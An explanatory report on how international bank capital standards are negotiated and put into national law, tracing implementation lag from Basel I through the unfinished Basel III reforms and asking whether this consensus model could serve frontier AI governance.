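# Can consensus standard-setting keep pace with AI? The time international standards take, from the Basel accords to frontier AI

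## How does an international financial standard come into force?

An international financial standard is a rule for banks or other financial firms that authorities from many countries agree on and that each country then puts into its own law. The best-known examples are the Basel accords, which set the minimum capital a bank must hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses on loans and trades before depositors and other creditors lose money. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which is made up of central banks and bank supervisors, adopted its first accord in 1988 and a major revision, Basel II, in 2004. Its members approved Basel III after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. No treaty backs these agreements. Negotiating a standard can take years, and it can take years more for every country to bring a matching rule into force.

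### Who sets the standards

The central bank governors of the G10, a group of industrial countries, founded the Basel Committee in 1974. Its first task, according to Barr and Miller's *Global Administrative Law* (2006), was to coordinate the response to an international banking crisis that followed the failure of Herstatt Bank in Germany. The committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, according to its *Organisation and governance*. Some countries send only their central bank, while the United States sends four institutions. Russia's central bank is still on the list but currently has no access to meetings. Finance ministries have no seat, so the negotiators are supervisors and central bankers rather than ministers or diplomats. The European Commission attends as an observer, a status that Ortino, in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International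 Governance*, considers equivalent to membership in practice.

The Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision (GHOS) oversees the committee. It appoints the committee's chair, sets the general direction of its work and endorses major decisions. Its members are the heads of the institutions that sit on the committee. Those institutions usually send a deputy governor or a head of banking supervision to the committee itself. The same institutions must therefore agree to an important standard twice, at two levels of seniority.

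The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a wider remit, coordinating national financial authorities and the bodies that write standards for banks, insurers and securities markets. The leaders of the G20, a forum of large advanced and emerging economies, created it in 2009 from an older, weaker forum. Its members do include finance ministries, as well as the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the Basel Committee itself. The Plenary, its only decision-making body, has 59 representatives from 25 jurisdictions and 14 from international bodies, according to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*. According to Ortino, the G20 takes the broad political decisions, the FSB turns them into proposals and coordinates the technical bodies, and the Basel Committee writes the detailed standards for banks.

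The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) both decide by consensus, meaning that they adopt a standard only when no member sustains an objection. Their standards are soft law, which means agreed norms with no legal force of their own. Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, members commit to implementing its standards at home within a timeframe the committee sets, but the committee's decisions have no legal force. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) contains a similar commitment in Article 6 and states in Article 23 that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

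A country that ignores a Basel standard breaks no law and, Ortino concludes, faces no legal penalty. Other pressures partly make up for this. Barr and Miller point out that banks need to meet Basel standards to take part in the most important financial markets, and that the IMF and the World Bank treat adoption as a sign of sound policy. More than 100 countries outside the Basel Committee adopted the 1988 accord, though they applied it very unevenly.

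### From a problem to a rule

The rules for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) illustrate the process well because different parts of them were at different stages in 2026. A G-SIB is a bank so large and so connected to others that its failure would endanger the financial system. The Basel Committee has a method for scoring each bank's importance, and the FSB publishes a list of G-SIBs every year. A bank with a higher score has to hold an additional layer of capital, called a buffer.

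Somebody first has to notice a problem and persuade the others that it deserves a rule. The Basel Committee has a standing group that looks for risks and vulnerabilities, and the FSB has a committee with a similar job. One problem in the G-SIB rules was window-dressing, in which a bank trims its business shortly before supervisors measure it and so looks less important than it is for the rest of the year. Authorities can delay this step because they lack the information to see a risk, or because their own banks profit from the gap in the rules. Ortino finds both causes in the years before 2007, when policymakers understood financial innovation poorly and private interests took advantage of it.

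Once the committee takes up a problem, experts from the member institutions draft a text in working groups. Any member organisation may join a group, as the Basel Committee's *Policy development and implementation review* (2018) explains. Every interested authority can therefore help write the text, and can also delay it by disputing a definition or a number, long before senior officials meet. While drafting, members pursue global stability but also want to protect the competitiveness of their own banks, and in Ortino's account the compromises between these aims tend to weaken the standard.

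The committee then publishes a consultation paper. Consultation is compulsory for standards and normally lasts 90 days, or 45 for technical amendments. At the same time, the committee runs quantitative impact studies, which estimate how a draft would affect real banks, and uses the results to set the final numbers. Banks have their best opportunity to slow a standard at this stage. They can dispute the estimates and argue for exemptions, and if they convince enough members, the text goes back to the drafters. In March 2026, GHOS endorsed a review of the governance and transparency of the G-SIB scoring method. Seven months later, on 16 October, the Basel Committee (2026) put its review out for consultation. At the usual 90 days, comments would close in mid-January 2027.

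The committee's amendments against window-dressing had reached the next stage, adoption, and it published the final version on the same October day. The committee generally meets three times a year, so a text not adopted at one meeting may wait about four months for the next, unless the chair calls an extra one. A single member's firm objection can cause that wait, and GHOS can cause another for major decisions.

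It is easier to see how officials test for consensus at the FSB, which has published its internal procedures (FSB, 2021). The secretariat circulates a document and gives members at least eight weekdays to comment, with shorter periods for final checks. It treats silence as meaning no comments. A member who needs longer can ask for an extension, and one who dislikes the text can ask for a discussion instead of a written exchange. The last check is a "fatal-flaw review", in which members may raise only objections serious enough to stop the document. If the secretariat cannot settle such an objection in writing, the Secretary General may propose a call or a meeting. If papers go out late, the item normally moves to the next meeting or call. These procedures make agreement the default, since a member has to act to block a document. They also give every member several ways to gain time without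 voting no.

Banks do not have to follow a standard adopted in Basel until their own country puts it into force. In the United States, the banking agencies publish a draft rule, collect comments and then issue a final version. Elsewhere, a parliament may have to pass a law. Legislators, ministers, courts and domestic banks that had no seat in Basel now have a say, and any of them can cause delay. Members agreed the final part of Basel III in 2017, but by March 2026 only about 75% of member jurisdictions had implemented the outstanding standards or were about to, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). This slow adoption is evidence against the view, held by critics whom Barr and Miller cite, that the national step is a formality in which regulators approve what they have already agreed among themselves. The committee's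 Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) checks whether members adopt the standards on time and faithfully. It can expose a late or weakened national rule but cannot replace one.

Finally, banks need time to prepare, and many rules then take full effect in steps. The G-SIB list of November 2026 raised the buffer of the French bank BNP Paribas from 1.5% to 2%. The higher buffer applies from 1 January 2028, as Gandel reported for Reuters in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (2026), so the bank has about thirteen months to find the capital. The Federal Reserve sets the buffer for American banks on the list. National authorities can delay this last stage too, by moving a start date or lengthening the steps. They can also go faster or further, because Basel standards are minimum requirements.

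### Implementation lag

The whole wait, from the recognition of a problem to the day a rule that addresses it is in force, is the implementation lag. It has three parts:

- **Negotiation time** runs from the first formal proposal of a standard to its adoption by the body that sets it.
- **Transposition time** runs from that adoption to the final national rule.
- **Phase-in** is the period in which a rule already in force rises by steps to its full strength.

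Implementation lag = negotiation time + transposition time + phase-in

With phase-in included, the sum covers the time until the rule applies in full. It is still a low estimate because it omits the time between the first awareness of a problem, which rarely has a firm date, and the first formal proposal. It also omits any gap between a final national rule and the first day banks must follow it.

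The split between negotiation time and transposition time matters because committee members control the first, while governments, legislatures and courts at home control most of the second. A reform that speeds up the talks in Basel may therefore not shorten transposition. Negotiators can also reach agreement quickly by allowing a long phase-in, so the adoption date can make the whole process look faster than it is. Transposition time differs from country to country, so each adopter of a standard has its own implementation lag.

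### Rules that come too late and rules that come too early

A long lag does little harm if the thing being regulated stays the same, but new technology may change before the rules arrive. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collected the arguments for the "pacing problem", the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it and that the gap is growing. On this view, technical knowledge accumulates at an accelerating rate, while legislatures deadlock, agencies take longer over each rule and courts need years to decide a case. As a result, some technologies fall under rules written for their predecessors, and others fall under no effective rule at all.

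In the volume's introduction, Andrew Askland uses privacy as an example. Lawmakers draft a privacy rule around current information technology, and the technology soon moves outside the rule's wording. Askland rejects the reply that such a gap is inevitable and that societies should learn to live with it. Judges, legislators and regulators all apply principles to facts, he argues, and if they misunderstand the facts, sound principles will not produce a sound result. His argument explains why a gap would be harmful, but measuring the gap in a given field requires two figures, the implementation lag of the rules and the time in which the technology changes enough to make them obsolete.

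Moving quickly also has drawbacks. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that to prevent harm from a technology, people must know that it does or will do harm and must still be able to change it, and that these two conditions seldom hold together. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him on the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Later the effects are plain, but the economy has grown around the technology and change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that by the time the risks are clear, groups with an interest in the technology's survival have formed and resist control.

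The 2018 essay treats this Collingridge dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but they support different advice. Someone who worries only about pace will want rules sooner. Collingridge's argument is also a warning that early rules rest on guesses, and that a wrong guess may be hard to undo once firms have invested in complying. His own answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. By that test, a standard-setting body must be able to revise a standard quickly as well as write the first version quickly. Consensus makes this harder, because the members who agreed to the original text must also agree to every change.

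### Why people who work on AI study this model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes within months, as developers release stronger ones.

These models cross borders as easily as money does, and a country that regulates them alone may fear losing business to a laxer neighbour. Bank supervisors had the same fear and responded without a treaty. Trade and foreign investment rely mainly on binding international law, whereas banking relies on networks of national regulators who agree on common standards and apply them at home. Ortino says that such non-binding standards, known as soft law, offer flexibility, speed, technical expertise and less formality, and he thinks they are well suited to fields where innovation is fast. Barr and Miller called the Basel Committee of 2006 a club by design, built "to reach agreement quickly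 and act flexibly". They also argued that its combination of international consultation and national rule-making could be a model for other international law-making.

That is an attractive precedent for people who want common rules on frontier AI while governments show little interest in a treaty. But it depends on national authorities with the power to write binding rules for the firms concerned and to inspect them, which banking already had in 1974. The FSB has put AI among its priorities for 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026), but its mandate covers the stability of the financial system, not the safety of AI models in general.

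## Why did Basel II take six years to negotiate?

Basel II replaced Basel I, which took only seven months to go from published draft to adoption. The Basel Committee issued the draft in December 1987, and the G10 governors approved the final text in July 1988. Banks had until the end of 1992 to meet it in full, according to the *History of the Basel Committee* by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee. But members had already been moving towards a common measure of capital since the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s, when the capital ratios of large international banks were falling while their risks grew. They also wanted to remove the advantage that lax national rules gave to some countries' banks. Barr and Miller describe the Basel I negotiations as closed, with little further debate in the United States or Europe once the governors had agreed.

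### What Basel I required

Basel I set a minimum ratio between a bank's capital and its assets, after weighting each asset for risk:

Capital ratio = capital ÷ (sum of each asset × its risk weight), which must be at least 8%

A bank that lent $1 million to a company needed at least $80,000 of capital against the loan, because company loans had a risk weight of 100% and the whole amount counted. Most home mortgages had a weight of 50%, so $1 million of mortgages required $40,000. A $1 million loan to a bank in an OECD country, weighted at 20%, required $16,000, and a bond issued by the government of an OECD country required no capital. These are the weights as American regulators applied them, set out in *Risk-Based Capital* (2007), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress.

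Basel I was easy to apply, but it treated a loan to a thriving company the same as a loan to a struggling one. A bank could therefore lend to weaker borrowers, who pay more interest, without holding any more capital. GAO calls this regulatory capital arbitrage, meaning that banks arrange their business around gaps in the rules. Basel I also had no capital charge for operational risk, the risk of loss from failed systems, staff errors or outside events. By the late 1990s, some large banks had begun to build models that used their own loss records to estimate how much capital each business line needed. Supervisors wanted to encourage these models and use them in setting the official capital requirement.

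### Counting the years

The G10 governors and heads of supervision endorsed Basel II on 26 June 2004, six years after the review began in 1998 and five years after the first consultation paper came out on 3 June 1999. Only the last five years count as negotiation time. The 1998 date comes from the Bank for International Settlements' *G10 central bank governors and heads of supervision endorse the publication* (2004), in which the governors and supervisors thanked everyone who had worked on Basel II "over the past six years". Barr and Miller date the decision to attempt a full revision to 1996, eight years before the endorsement.

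The first paper proposed better minimum requirements, closer review by supervisors and more public disclosure by banks, and it drew more than 200 comment letters. A second, much longer version in January 2001 drew 259 comments, and a third in April 2003 drew 187. The minimum requirements caused most of the difficulty. The final text let banks choose a standardised approach to credit risk, which relied on outside credit ratings, or one of two approaches that relied partly on the banks' own estimates.

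### Models and impact studies

Under the most advanced approach, a bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default, how much the borrower will owe then and what share of that amount the bank will lose. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss. A $1 million loan with a 1% chance of default in a year and a 40% loss after default has an expected loss of $4,000. The bank then puts its estimates into the committee's formula, which sets the capital needed to cover losses well above the expected level.

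Nobody could tell from such a formula how it would affect a given bank, so the committee ran four rounds of quantitative impact studies, in which more than 350 banks from over 40 countries took part, as Barr and Miller report. The committee also wanted to keep total required capital in the banking system about the same while lowering it for banks that adopted the advanced approaches, and these aims were hard to combine. Each change to the formulas could upset that balance, so a concession to one group of banks could mean another round of estimates.

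The treatment of expected losses shows how a technical point could reopen the text late in the talks. Banks set aside reserves for the losses they expect on their loans, and hold capital for losses beyond that. The negotiators had to decide how far reserves should count towards the new capital requirement. In October 2003, six months after the third paper, the committee issued a separate proposal on credit losses. It received 52 responses and published revisions in January 2004. Under the resulting method, a bank compares its reserves with its total expected losses to work out how much of the reserves it may count. Members settled the remaining issues that May.

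### German firms and American banks

The new approach would require banks to hold more capital against loans to companies with a higher risk of default, and European banks feared that this would raise the capital charge on small-business loans. They relied on such lending more than American banks did and expected to lose ground to them. Gerhard Schröder, then German chancellor, opposed the January 2001 draft, arguing that it would reduce German banks' lending to small firms, and the Japanese and Italian governments sided with him. The committee postponed the final version that year. In 2002 it announced agreement on several disputed points, including a lower capital charge for small-business loans.

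Banks also fought the new charge for operational risk. In the same round of concessions, the committee dropped a proposed minimum for that charge and gave supervisors more discretion over it. In October 2002 Michael Oxley, who chaired the US House committee on financial services, and Barney Frank, a fellow member of Congress, wrote to Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, with concerns about how operational risk would be measured. House committees held hearings on the accord in February and June 2003. A bill introduced that year, H.R. 2043, would have set up a procedure for deciding the US position in Basel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New Basel Capital Accord*.

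The bill addressed a real problem, because four federal agencies supervised American banks and disagreed in public. The Federal Reserve broadly supported the draft. The Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the agency that supervises national banks, objected to the draft's complexity. He told a House hearing that pressure from Congress would strengthen his negotiating position in Basel. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, published an analysis suggesting that required capital would fall too far. In August 2003, four years into the consultations, the agencies were still asking the American public what position to take in the negotiations. Most of the 125 replies came from the industry.

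### QIS-4 and the American rule

After Basel II was adopted in June 2004, the dispute moved to the national level. Within three weeks, the European Commission proposed a directive to apply Basel II to all EU banks. The American agencies first wanted a better estimate of its domestic effects, and in October 2004 they began the fourth quantitative impact study (QIS-4).

Twenty-six institutions took part in the fourth impact study. Each applied the advanced approaches to its own business, compared the result with the existing rules and filled in a questionnaire about its data and methods. The agencies set no minimum standard for these calculations and did not check them. The results, published in the Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006), showed that required capital would fall by 15.5% for the group as a whole and by 26% at the median institution.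 It would fall by 74% for home equity loans and 61% for other residential mortgages, but rise by 66% for credit cards. An earlier study, begun in 2002, had estimated a 6% overall fall for American participants.

The banks' answers also varied widely for the same risks. Donald Powell, the chairman of the FDIC, told the Senate banking committee that banks had assigned identical mortgages risk weights of anywhere from 5% to 80% (Powell, 2005, *Development of the New Basel Capital Accords*). With an 8% minimum, a $100,000 mortgage would require between $400 and $6,400 of capital, compared with $4,000 under Basel I.

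Part of the fall came from the study's date, because the economy was healthy in 2004. The agencies calculated that requirements for some types of loan could rise or fall by 20% or more over an economic cycle. Many banks had less than the five to seven years of data that Basel II demanded, and only a handful had adjusted any of their loss estimates for a downturn. But few banks could identify all the loans whose guarantees or collateral would have lowered the charge, which pushed the figures up. The agencies concluded that they could not tell whether QIS-4 had overstated or understated the eventual requirement.

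Powell took a firmer view. FDIC staff thought the formulas produced much of the fall, so better data would not fix it. They compared the new requirements with the American leverage ratio, a simple measure of capital against total assets with no risk weights. If the 26 institutions held only the capital that Basel II required, 17 would fall below the level that American law treats as adequate, compared with three under the existing risk-based rules.

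The agencies had planned to publish their draft rule in the summer of 2005, but that April they postponed it, as the finance magazine *CFO* reported. In September they announced a slower timetable with more safeguards. A bank's capital requirement could not fall below 95% of the Basel I level in the first transition year, 90% in the second and 85% in the third, whereas the international text set floors of 90% and 80% over two years. The agencies also kept the leverage ratio. Their draft appeared in September 2006, more than two years after adoption in Basel. The final rule, which GAO reviewed in *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (2007), followed in December 2007, about three and a half years after adoption.

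Even then, a bank could switch to the new method only after completing a parallel run to its supervisor's satisfaction, calculating its capital under both the old and new rules for at least four consecutive quarters. The first parallel runs could start in January 2008. In February 2014 regulators allowed eight bank holding companies, including JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, to use the advanced approaches from the second quarter of that year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework* (2014). Wells Fargo followed a year later. By 2014 these firms also had to satisfy the ordinary risk-based rules, so a low result from their own models could no longer reduce the capital they needed.

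| Stage | Basel I | Basel II |
|---|---|---|
| First consultation paper | December 1987 | June 1999 |
| Adoption | July 1988 | June 2004 |
| Negotiation time | 7 months | 5 years |
| American rule | 1989 | December 2007 |
| In use at large American banks | Fully by the end of 1992 | From the second quarter of 2014 at eight groups |

Basel I was fully in force five years after its first draft. Negotiating Basel II took five years by itself, and eight American banking groups began using its advanced approaches almost fifteen years after its first draft.

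### Technical difficulty or a fight over costs?

Measuring risk was a real problem, but it probably wasn't what delayed agreement, because the committee adopted the text in June 2004 without solving it. Within a year, QIS-4 showed the American agencies that banks still gave different estimates of risk for the same loan, even after years of preparation. Operational risk was even harder to measure, because severe losses are rare and banks had only begun to collect data on them.

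The delay in 2001 and 2002 is more consistent with a conflict over costs. The committee postponed its text after three governments and many banks objected, and the progress it reported in 2002 included concessions on the points they had raised. Barr and Miller are more cautious about the causes. They attribute the postponement to both the complexity of the proposal and the controversy, and they cannot separate the influence of outside comments from that of discussions among the regulators.

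Basel II's technical design seems to have prolonged the conflict over costs. That conflict alone cannot explain the six years, because Basel I also shifted costs between national banking systems and took far less time. Basel I used a few fixed weights, so negotiators had few numbers to argue about and any bank could work out its own capital requirement in advance. Basel II made the requirement depend on each bank's data, so nobody knew who would gain or lose until the banks had run the figures, and each new set of figures gave someone a reason to object.

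The American delay had a different cause from the German one. Large banks stood to gain from lower capital requirements, but their regulators objected that the reductions were too big. Smaller banks feared competition from rivals that could now lend with less capital. In response, the agencies drafted a separate revision of Basel I for banks outside the new regime, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Basel Accords* describes. The agencies then had to write two rules and strike a balance between them, and GAO found that their different outlooks had made it hard for the four agencies to agree even on a draft of the main rule. That draft also left out the lower capital charge for small-business loans that the committee had conceded to Germany in 2002.

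### What banks did in the meantime

While the talks went on, banks continued to adapt to Basel I. An important method was securitisation, in which a bank pools loans and sells them to a separate company that pays for them by issuing bonds backed by the borrowers' payments. For example, a bank with $100 million of company loans needed $8 million of capital. If it sold the safest $80 million, its requirement fell to $1.6 million, although it still held the loans most likely to go bad. GAO reported significant growth in securitisation and attributed it partly to this kind of arbitrage. The Congressional Research Service's *Basel II in the United States* adds that banks that moved assets off their balance sheets often ended up with too little capital for their risks.

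National regulators could act before the Basel committee did. In 2001 the American agencies changed their capital rules for securitisations along the lines of the early Basel II proposals, three years before the committee adopted them. Other countries did not make the change then. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised American investment banks, also moved early. The European Union required foreign financial groups to have group-wide supervision if they operated there without a separate European holding company, and in 2004 the SEC created a voluntary scheme that met this requirement. Five investment banking groups joined, and four used the advanced Basel II approach to credit risk. The SEC worked directly from the international text because the banking agencies had not yet issued guidance. As a single regulator facing an outside deadline, it put a version of Basel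 II to use years before the four banking agencies could agree on theirs for commercial banks.

When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the United States had a final rule for its largest banks but had only proposed the simpler option for the others, according to GAO's *Risk-Based Capital*, a follow-up to the 2007 report of the same title. It is doubtful that faster adoption would have made American banks safer. A more risk-sensitive rule would have weakened one motive for securitisation, since banks would have gained less by selling safe loans and keeping risky ones. But based on the imperfect QIS-4 figures, it would also have cut the capital required for residential mortgages by more than half and for securitisations by about 18%. In July 2009 the Basel Committee itself tightened Basel II's treatment of complex securitisations.

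## Why is the last part of Basel III still not in force everywhere?

The first part of Basel III dates from 2010. The Basel Committee agreed the final reforms in December 2017 and revised the part on trading risk in January 2019. The reforms were due to take effect in January 2022, but GHOS, the Committee's oversight body, postponed the date to January 2023. By the end of September 2026, fewer than half of the member jurisdictions had all the reforms in force. The United States, home to eight global systemically important banks, still had no final rule two months later.

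### What the reforms of 2017 and 2019 change

Basel II let large banks use their own estimates of risk, and the American impact study of 2004 showed that banks could reach very different figures for the same mortgage. The 2017 reforms limit that freedom. Banks must replace their own models of operational risk with a standard formula that sets the capital they need based on their income and past losses. For loans to large companies and other banks, they may still estimate the chance of default, but not the share of the loan they would lose if it happened. The reforms also set minimum values for the estimates that banks may still make.

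The output floor then limits how much capital a bank can save by using models at all. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its permitted models and once with the standardised approach, and uses the larger of two numbers:

Risk-weighted assets = the larger of (result with models) and (72.5% × result with the standardised approach)

Suppose a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets as $60 billion using its own models and $100 billion using the standardised approach. Under the full 72.5% floor, it must use $72.5 billion. With a minimum ratio of 8%, it then needs $5.8 billion of capital rather than $4.8 billion. The floor starts at 50% and rises to 72.5% over five years, so it would not affect this bank until it passed 60%. At 65%, the bank would need $5.2 billion.

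The 2019 rules cover market risk, the risk of losses when the prices of bonds, shares and other traded assets change. Until then, the main measure was value-at-risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed only on a small share of days. The new rules use expected shortfall, the average loss on those days. Two trading desks that each lose more than $10 million on one day in a hundred have the same value-at-risk, $10 million, even if one loses $12 million on average on those days and the other loses $80 million. The new rules also take into account that some positions take longer to sell than others.

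Supervisors must also approve market risk models desk by desk. Each desk has to show that its model's results match the profits and losses in the bank's books and that the model would have predicted past losses reasonably well. A desk that fails must use a standardised method, which usually requires more capital.

The committee itself struggled with the market risk rules. It published its first consultation paper on them in May 2012, adopted a text in January 2016 and revised it three years later because of problems with its design and calibration. Including the revision, the committee negotiated these rules for almost seven years, longer than it spent on the whole of Basel II.

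### Due dates and actual dates

In March 2020, GHOS postponed the final reforms by one year so that banks and supervisors could deal with the effects of the Covid-19 pandemic. The start date moved from January 2022 to January 2023, and the last step of the output floor moved from 2027 to 2028. The decision took weeks, and no member had to change its law to agree to it. But the deferral accounts for only one year of the delay. At the end of September 2026, three years and nine months after the revised start date, the reforms were still not in force everywhere.

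The Basel Committee (2026) reported that three quarters of member jurisdictions had published rules adopting all the standards due in January 2023 by the end of September. Banks in 47% of jurisdictions were already applying all of them. The committee's assessment schedule lists 19 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one and excluding Russia, so 47% probably means nine jurisdictions.

Many countries have brought most of the last Basel III standards into force but not the market risk rules, which cover trading. The rules for credit risk and operational risk, together with the output floor, were in force in around 85% of jurisdictions. Nearly 70% had the rule on credit valuation adjustment, which covers losses on derivatives when the other party becomes less creditworthy. The market risk rules were in force in more than 40%, and only one more jurisdiction had brought them into force in the previous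 twelve months.

The committee expects implementation to be nearly complete by the first half of 2027, since almost all members have announced that banks must comply by April of that year. That forecast relies on announced dates, and several members have already moved theirs.

RCAP tracks this progress by having members report which standards they have adopted, and the committee publishes their answers on a dashboard. Assessors later compare each jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text and publish a report. Other supervisors, investors and the press can see the results, but RCAP cannot set a national deadline or fine a country. In 2014 its assessors graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the grade carried no penalty.

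The assessments are also slow. The Basel Committee plans to publish its reports on the revised rules for risk-weighted assets between late 2026, starting with Hong Kong, and the second quarter of 2030. The reports on the United States, the EU and Switzerland are due in the second quarter of 2029, more than eleven years after members agreed the reforms. Countries that adopt late therefore face little early scrutiny of what their rules contain.

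### The American proposal of 2023

In the United States, where the reforms are known as the Basel III endgame, the three federal banking agencies published their first proposal in July 2023, more than five and a half years after the agreement in Basel. The proposal covered all banks with at least $100 billion in assets, a much wider group than the largest international banks. *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), by the law firm Simpson Thacher, compares the proposal with its successor and shows that it was also stricter than the Basel agreement in several places.

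The agencies' 2023 plan would have added 20 percentage points to each Basel risk weight for mortgages and 10 points for most consumer loans. Under the Basel text, a $400,000 mortgage on a home worth $530,000 has a weight of 30% and needs $9,600 of capital at the 8% minimum. The plan would have raised the weight to 50% and the capital to $16,000. It would also have let a bank's record of operational losses increase its capital charge but never reduce it.

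Estimates of the total effect differ. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) puts the increase in required capital at 16% for the affected bank holding companies. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reports up to 20%. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) gives 9% for the 2023 plan, but EconoTimes attributes that figure to a 2024 revision. The safer average therefore seems to be 16%, with 20% as an upper figure for particular banks.

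Portfolio reports that banks lobbied hard to soften the plan. Commenters argued that the rules would make it more expensive for manufacturers, cities and pension funds to hedge risks with derivatives. They asked the agencies to give credit for private mortgage insurance, which covers part of a lender's loss, and to adopt Basel's lower risk weight for loans to small firms. Because both requests concerned borrowers who would pay more under the plan, the case was easier to present to Congress and the public than a complaint about bank profits.

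In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a milder version that would have raised capital requirements by 9% for the eight largest banks. The agencies never formally proposed it. After President Trump took office in 2025, the agencies got new leaders, and Michelle Bowman replaced Barr as vice chair.

### The American proposal of 2026

On 19 March 2026 the agencies published a new plan and two related proposals (Federal Reserve, *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, 2026). Together, the three would lower capital requirements for banks of all sizes in an effort to increase lending, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026).

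The new plan removes most of the additions of 2023. It also departs from the Basel text in the other direction:

| | Basel standard | 2023 proposal | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that must apply the full rules | Internationally active banks | At least $100 billion in assets | About $700 billion or more in assets |
| Output floor | 72.5% | 72.5% | None |
| Mortgages | Weight depends on size of loan relative to home value | Basel weight plus 20 points | Basel weight |
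| Most consumer loans | Weight depends on type of loan | Basel weight plus 10 points | Basel weight |
| Small-business loans | 85% weight | No special weight | No special weight |
| Past operational losses | Can raise or lower the charge | Can only raise the charge | No effect |

The agencies would also abolish the advanced approaches, the model-based rules for credit and operational risk that American banks began using in 2014. Large banks currently calculate their risk-weighted assets under two sets of rules, and the new plan would leave one. The lack of an output floor matters mainly for market risk, because banks could still use models there but not for credit risk. The plan would cap the market risk requirement at the standardised result. If the standardised method gave $100 million, a bank whose models gave $70 million would need $70 million, and a bank whose models gave $130 million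 would need $100 million.

The new Basel rules alone would slightly raise the largest banks' capital requirements, but two other changes would more than offset the increase. Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026) estimated the effects in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, a staff memo to the Federal Reserve's board. Their estimates are for common equity tier 1, the highest-quality capital, which consists mainly of shares and retained profits. The Basel rules would raise the requirement by 1.4%, because the increase in capital charges for trading slightly exceeds the decrease for lending. A separate proposal to reduce the extra buffer for the eight most important banks would lower it by 3.8%. Changes to the annual stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates each bank's losses in a severe recession, would lower it by a further 2.4%. Together,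 the three changes would lower the requirement by 4.8%.

The change varies widely around that average, with a standard deviation of about 8.7% across the nine largest bank holding companies, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). Some banks could therefore face higher requirements, while others could benefit far more than average.

Barr, who remained on the board as a governor, cast the only vote against the proposals. In his dissent, *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) counted more than 20 material points at which the plan is weaker than Basel III. He objected most to the treatment of market risk, since the complex securities that caused heavy losses in 2008 were a main reason for the reform. He criticised the missing floor, the lower charge for risks with too little price data to model, and the plan to give all securitisations the favourable treatment that Basel reserves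 for simple and transparent ones.

Barr and the staff also disagree about the combined effect of the new trading rules and the stress test changes. The staff expected requirements for market and operational risk to stay about the same, because the new Basel charges would replace losses that the stress tests currently count. Barr said the market risk changes and the new stress tests would together cut the largest banks' overall requirements by 5.8%. He put the total fall in tier 1 capital, a slightly broader measure, at 6%, or $60 billion, including the effect of a 2025 rule that relaxed a leverage requirement.

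Comments closed on 18 June 2026. According to Portfolio, large banks broadly supported the plan but wanted changes. They objected to a new capital requirement for credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, such as the unused limit on a credit card. Banks currently need no capital for these. Under the plan, 10% of the unused amount would count as a loan, so a card with $10,000 of unused credit would add $1,000 to the bank's exposure. Banks argued that they might have to cut limits. Regulators doubted that banks would cancel credit lines in a crisis.

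On 1 December 2026 Bowman told the House Financial Services Committee that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rule by the end of the year, as Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters in *Bowman*. She called the work long overdue, saying more than ten years had passed since agreement on the core standards, according to the Turkish business magazine Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*. Her count must include earlier parts of Basel III, since the final text was then nine years old. American transposition had therefore taken nine years so far, compared with three and a half for Basel II, and any phase-in would add to that.

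### How the delay spread to Europe

The European Union brought most of the final reforms into force in January 2025 but postponed the market risk rules twice, first to January 2026 and then to January 2027. The European Commission argued that European banks would otherwise be at a disadvantage to American banks, which did not yet face those rules. In January 2025 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its entire package by a year, to January 2027, because the American timetable was uncertain. It later proposed to delay the use of internal models for market risk until January 2028.

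Competition between banks may explain why fewer than half of members apply the market risk rules, while about 85% have adopted the credit risk rules without waiting for the United States. Banks from New York, London, Frankfurt and Paris compete most directly for the same customers in trading. A large investor can buy a derivative from any of them, so a bank with a higher capital charge may have to quote a worse price. Mortgages and small-business loans are more local. However, the market risk rules are also the hardest to put into practice, because banks need new data and must test each trading desk separately. The RCAP figures alone don't show how much each cause contributes, but the reasons the EU and Britain gave for their postponements point to competition.

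A delay like this can spread even when every government supports the rules in principle, because each may prefer that its own banks not be the first to bear the cost. Basel sets a date but no penalty for missing it, so a country loses little by waiting and may lose business if it acts alone. The United States has particular influence because its banks have such a large share of global trading.

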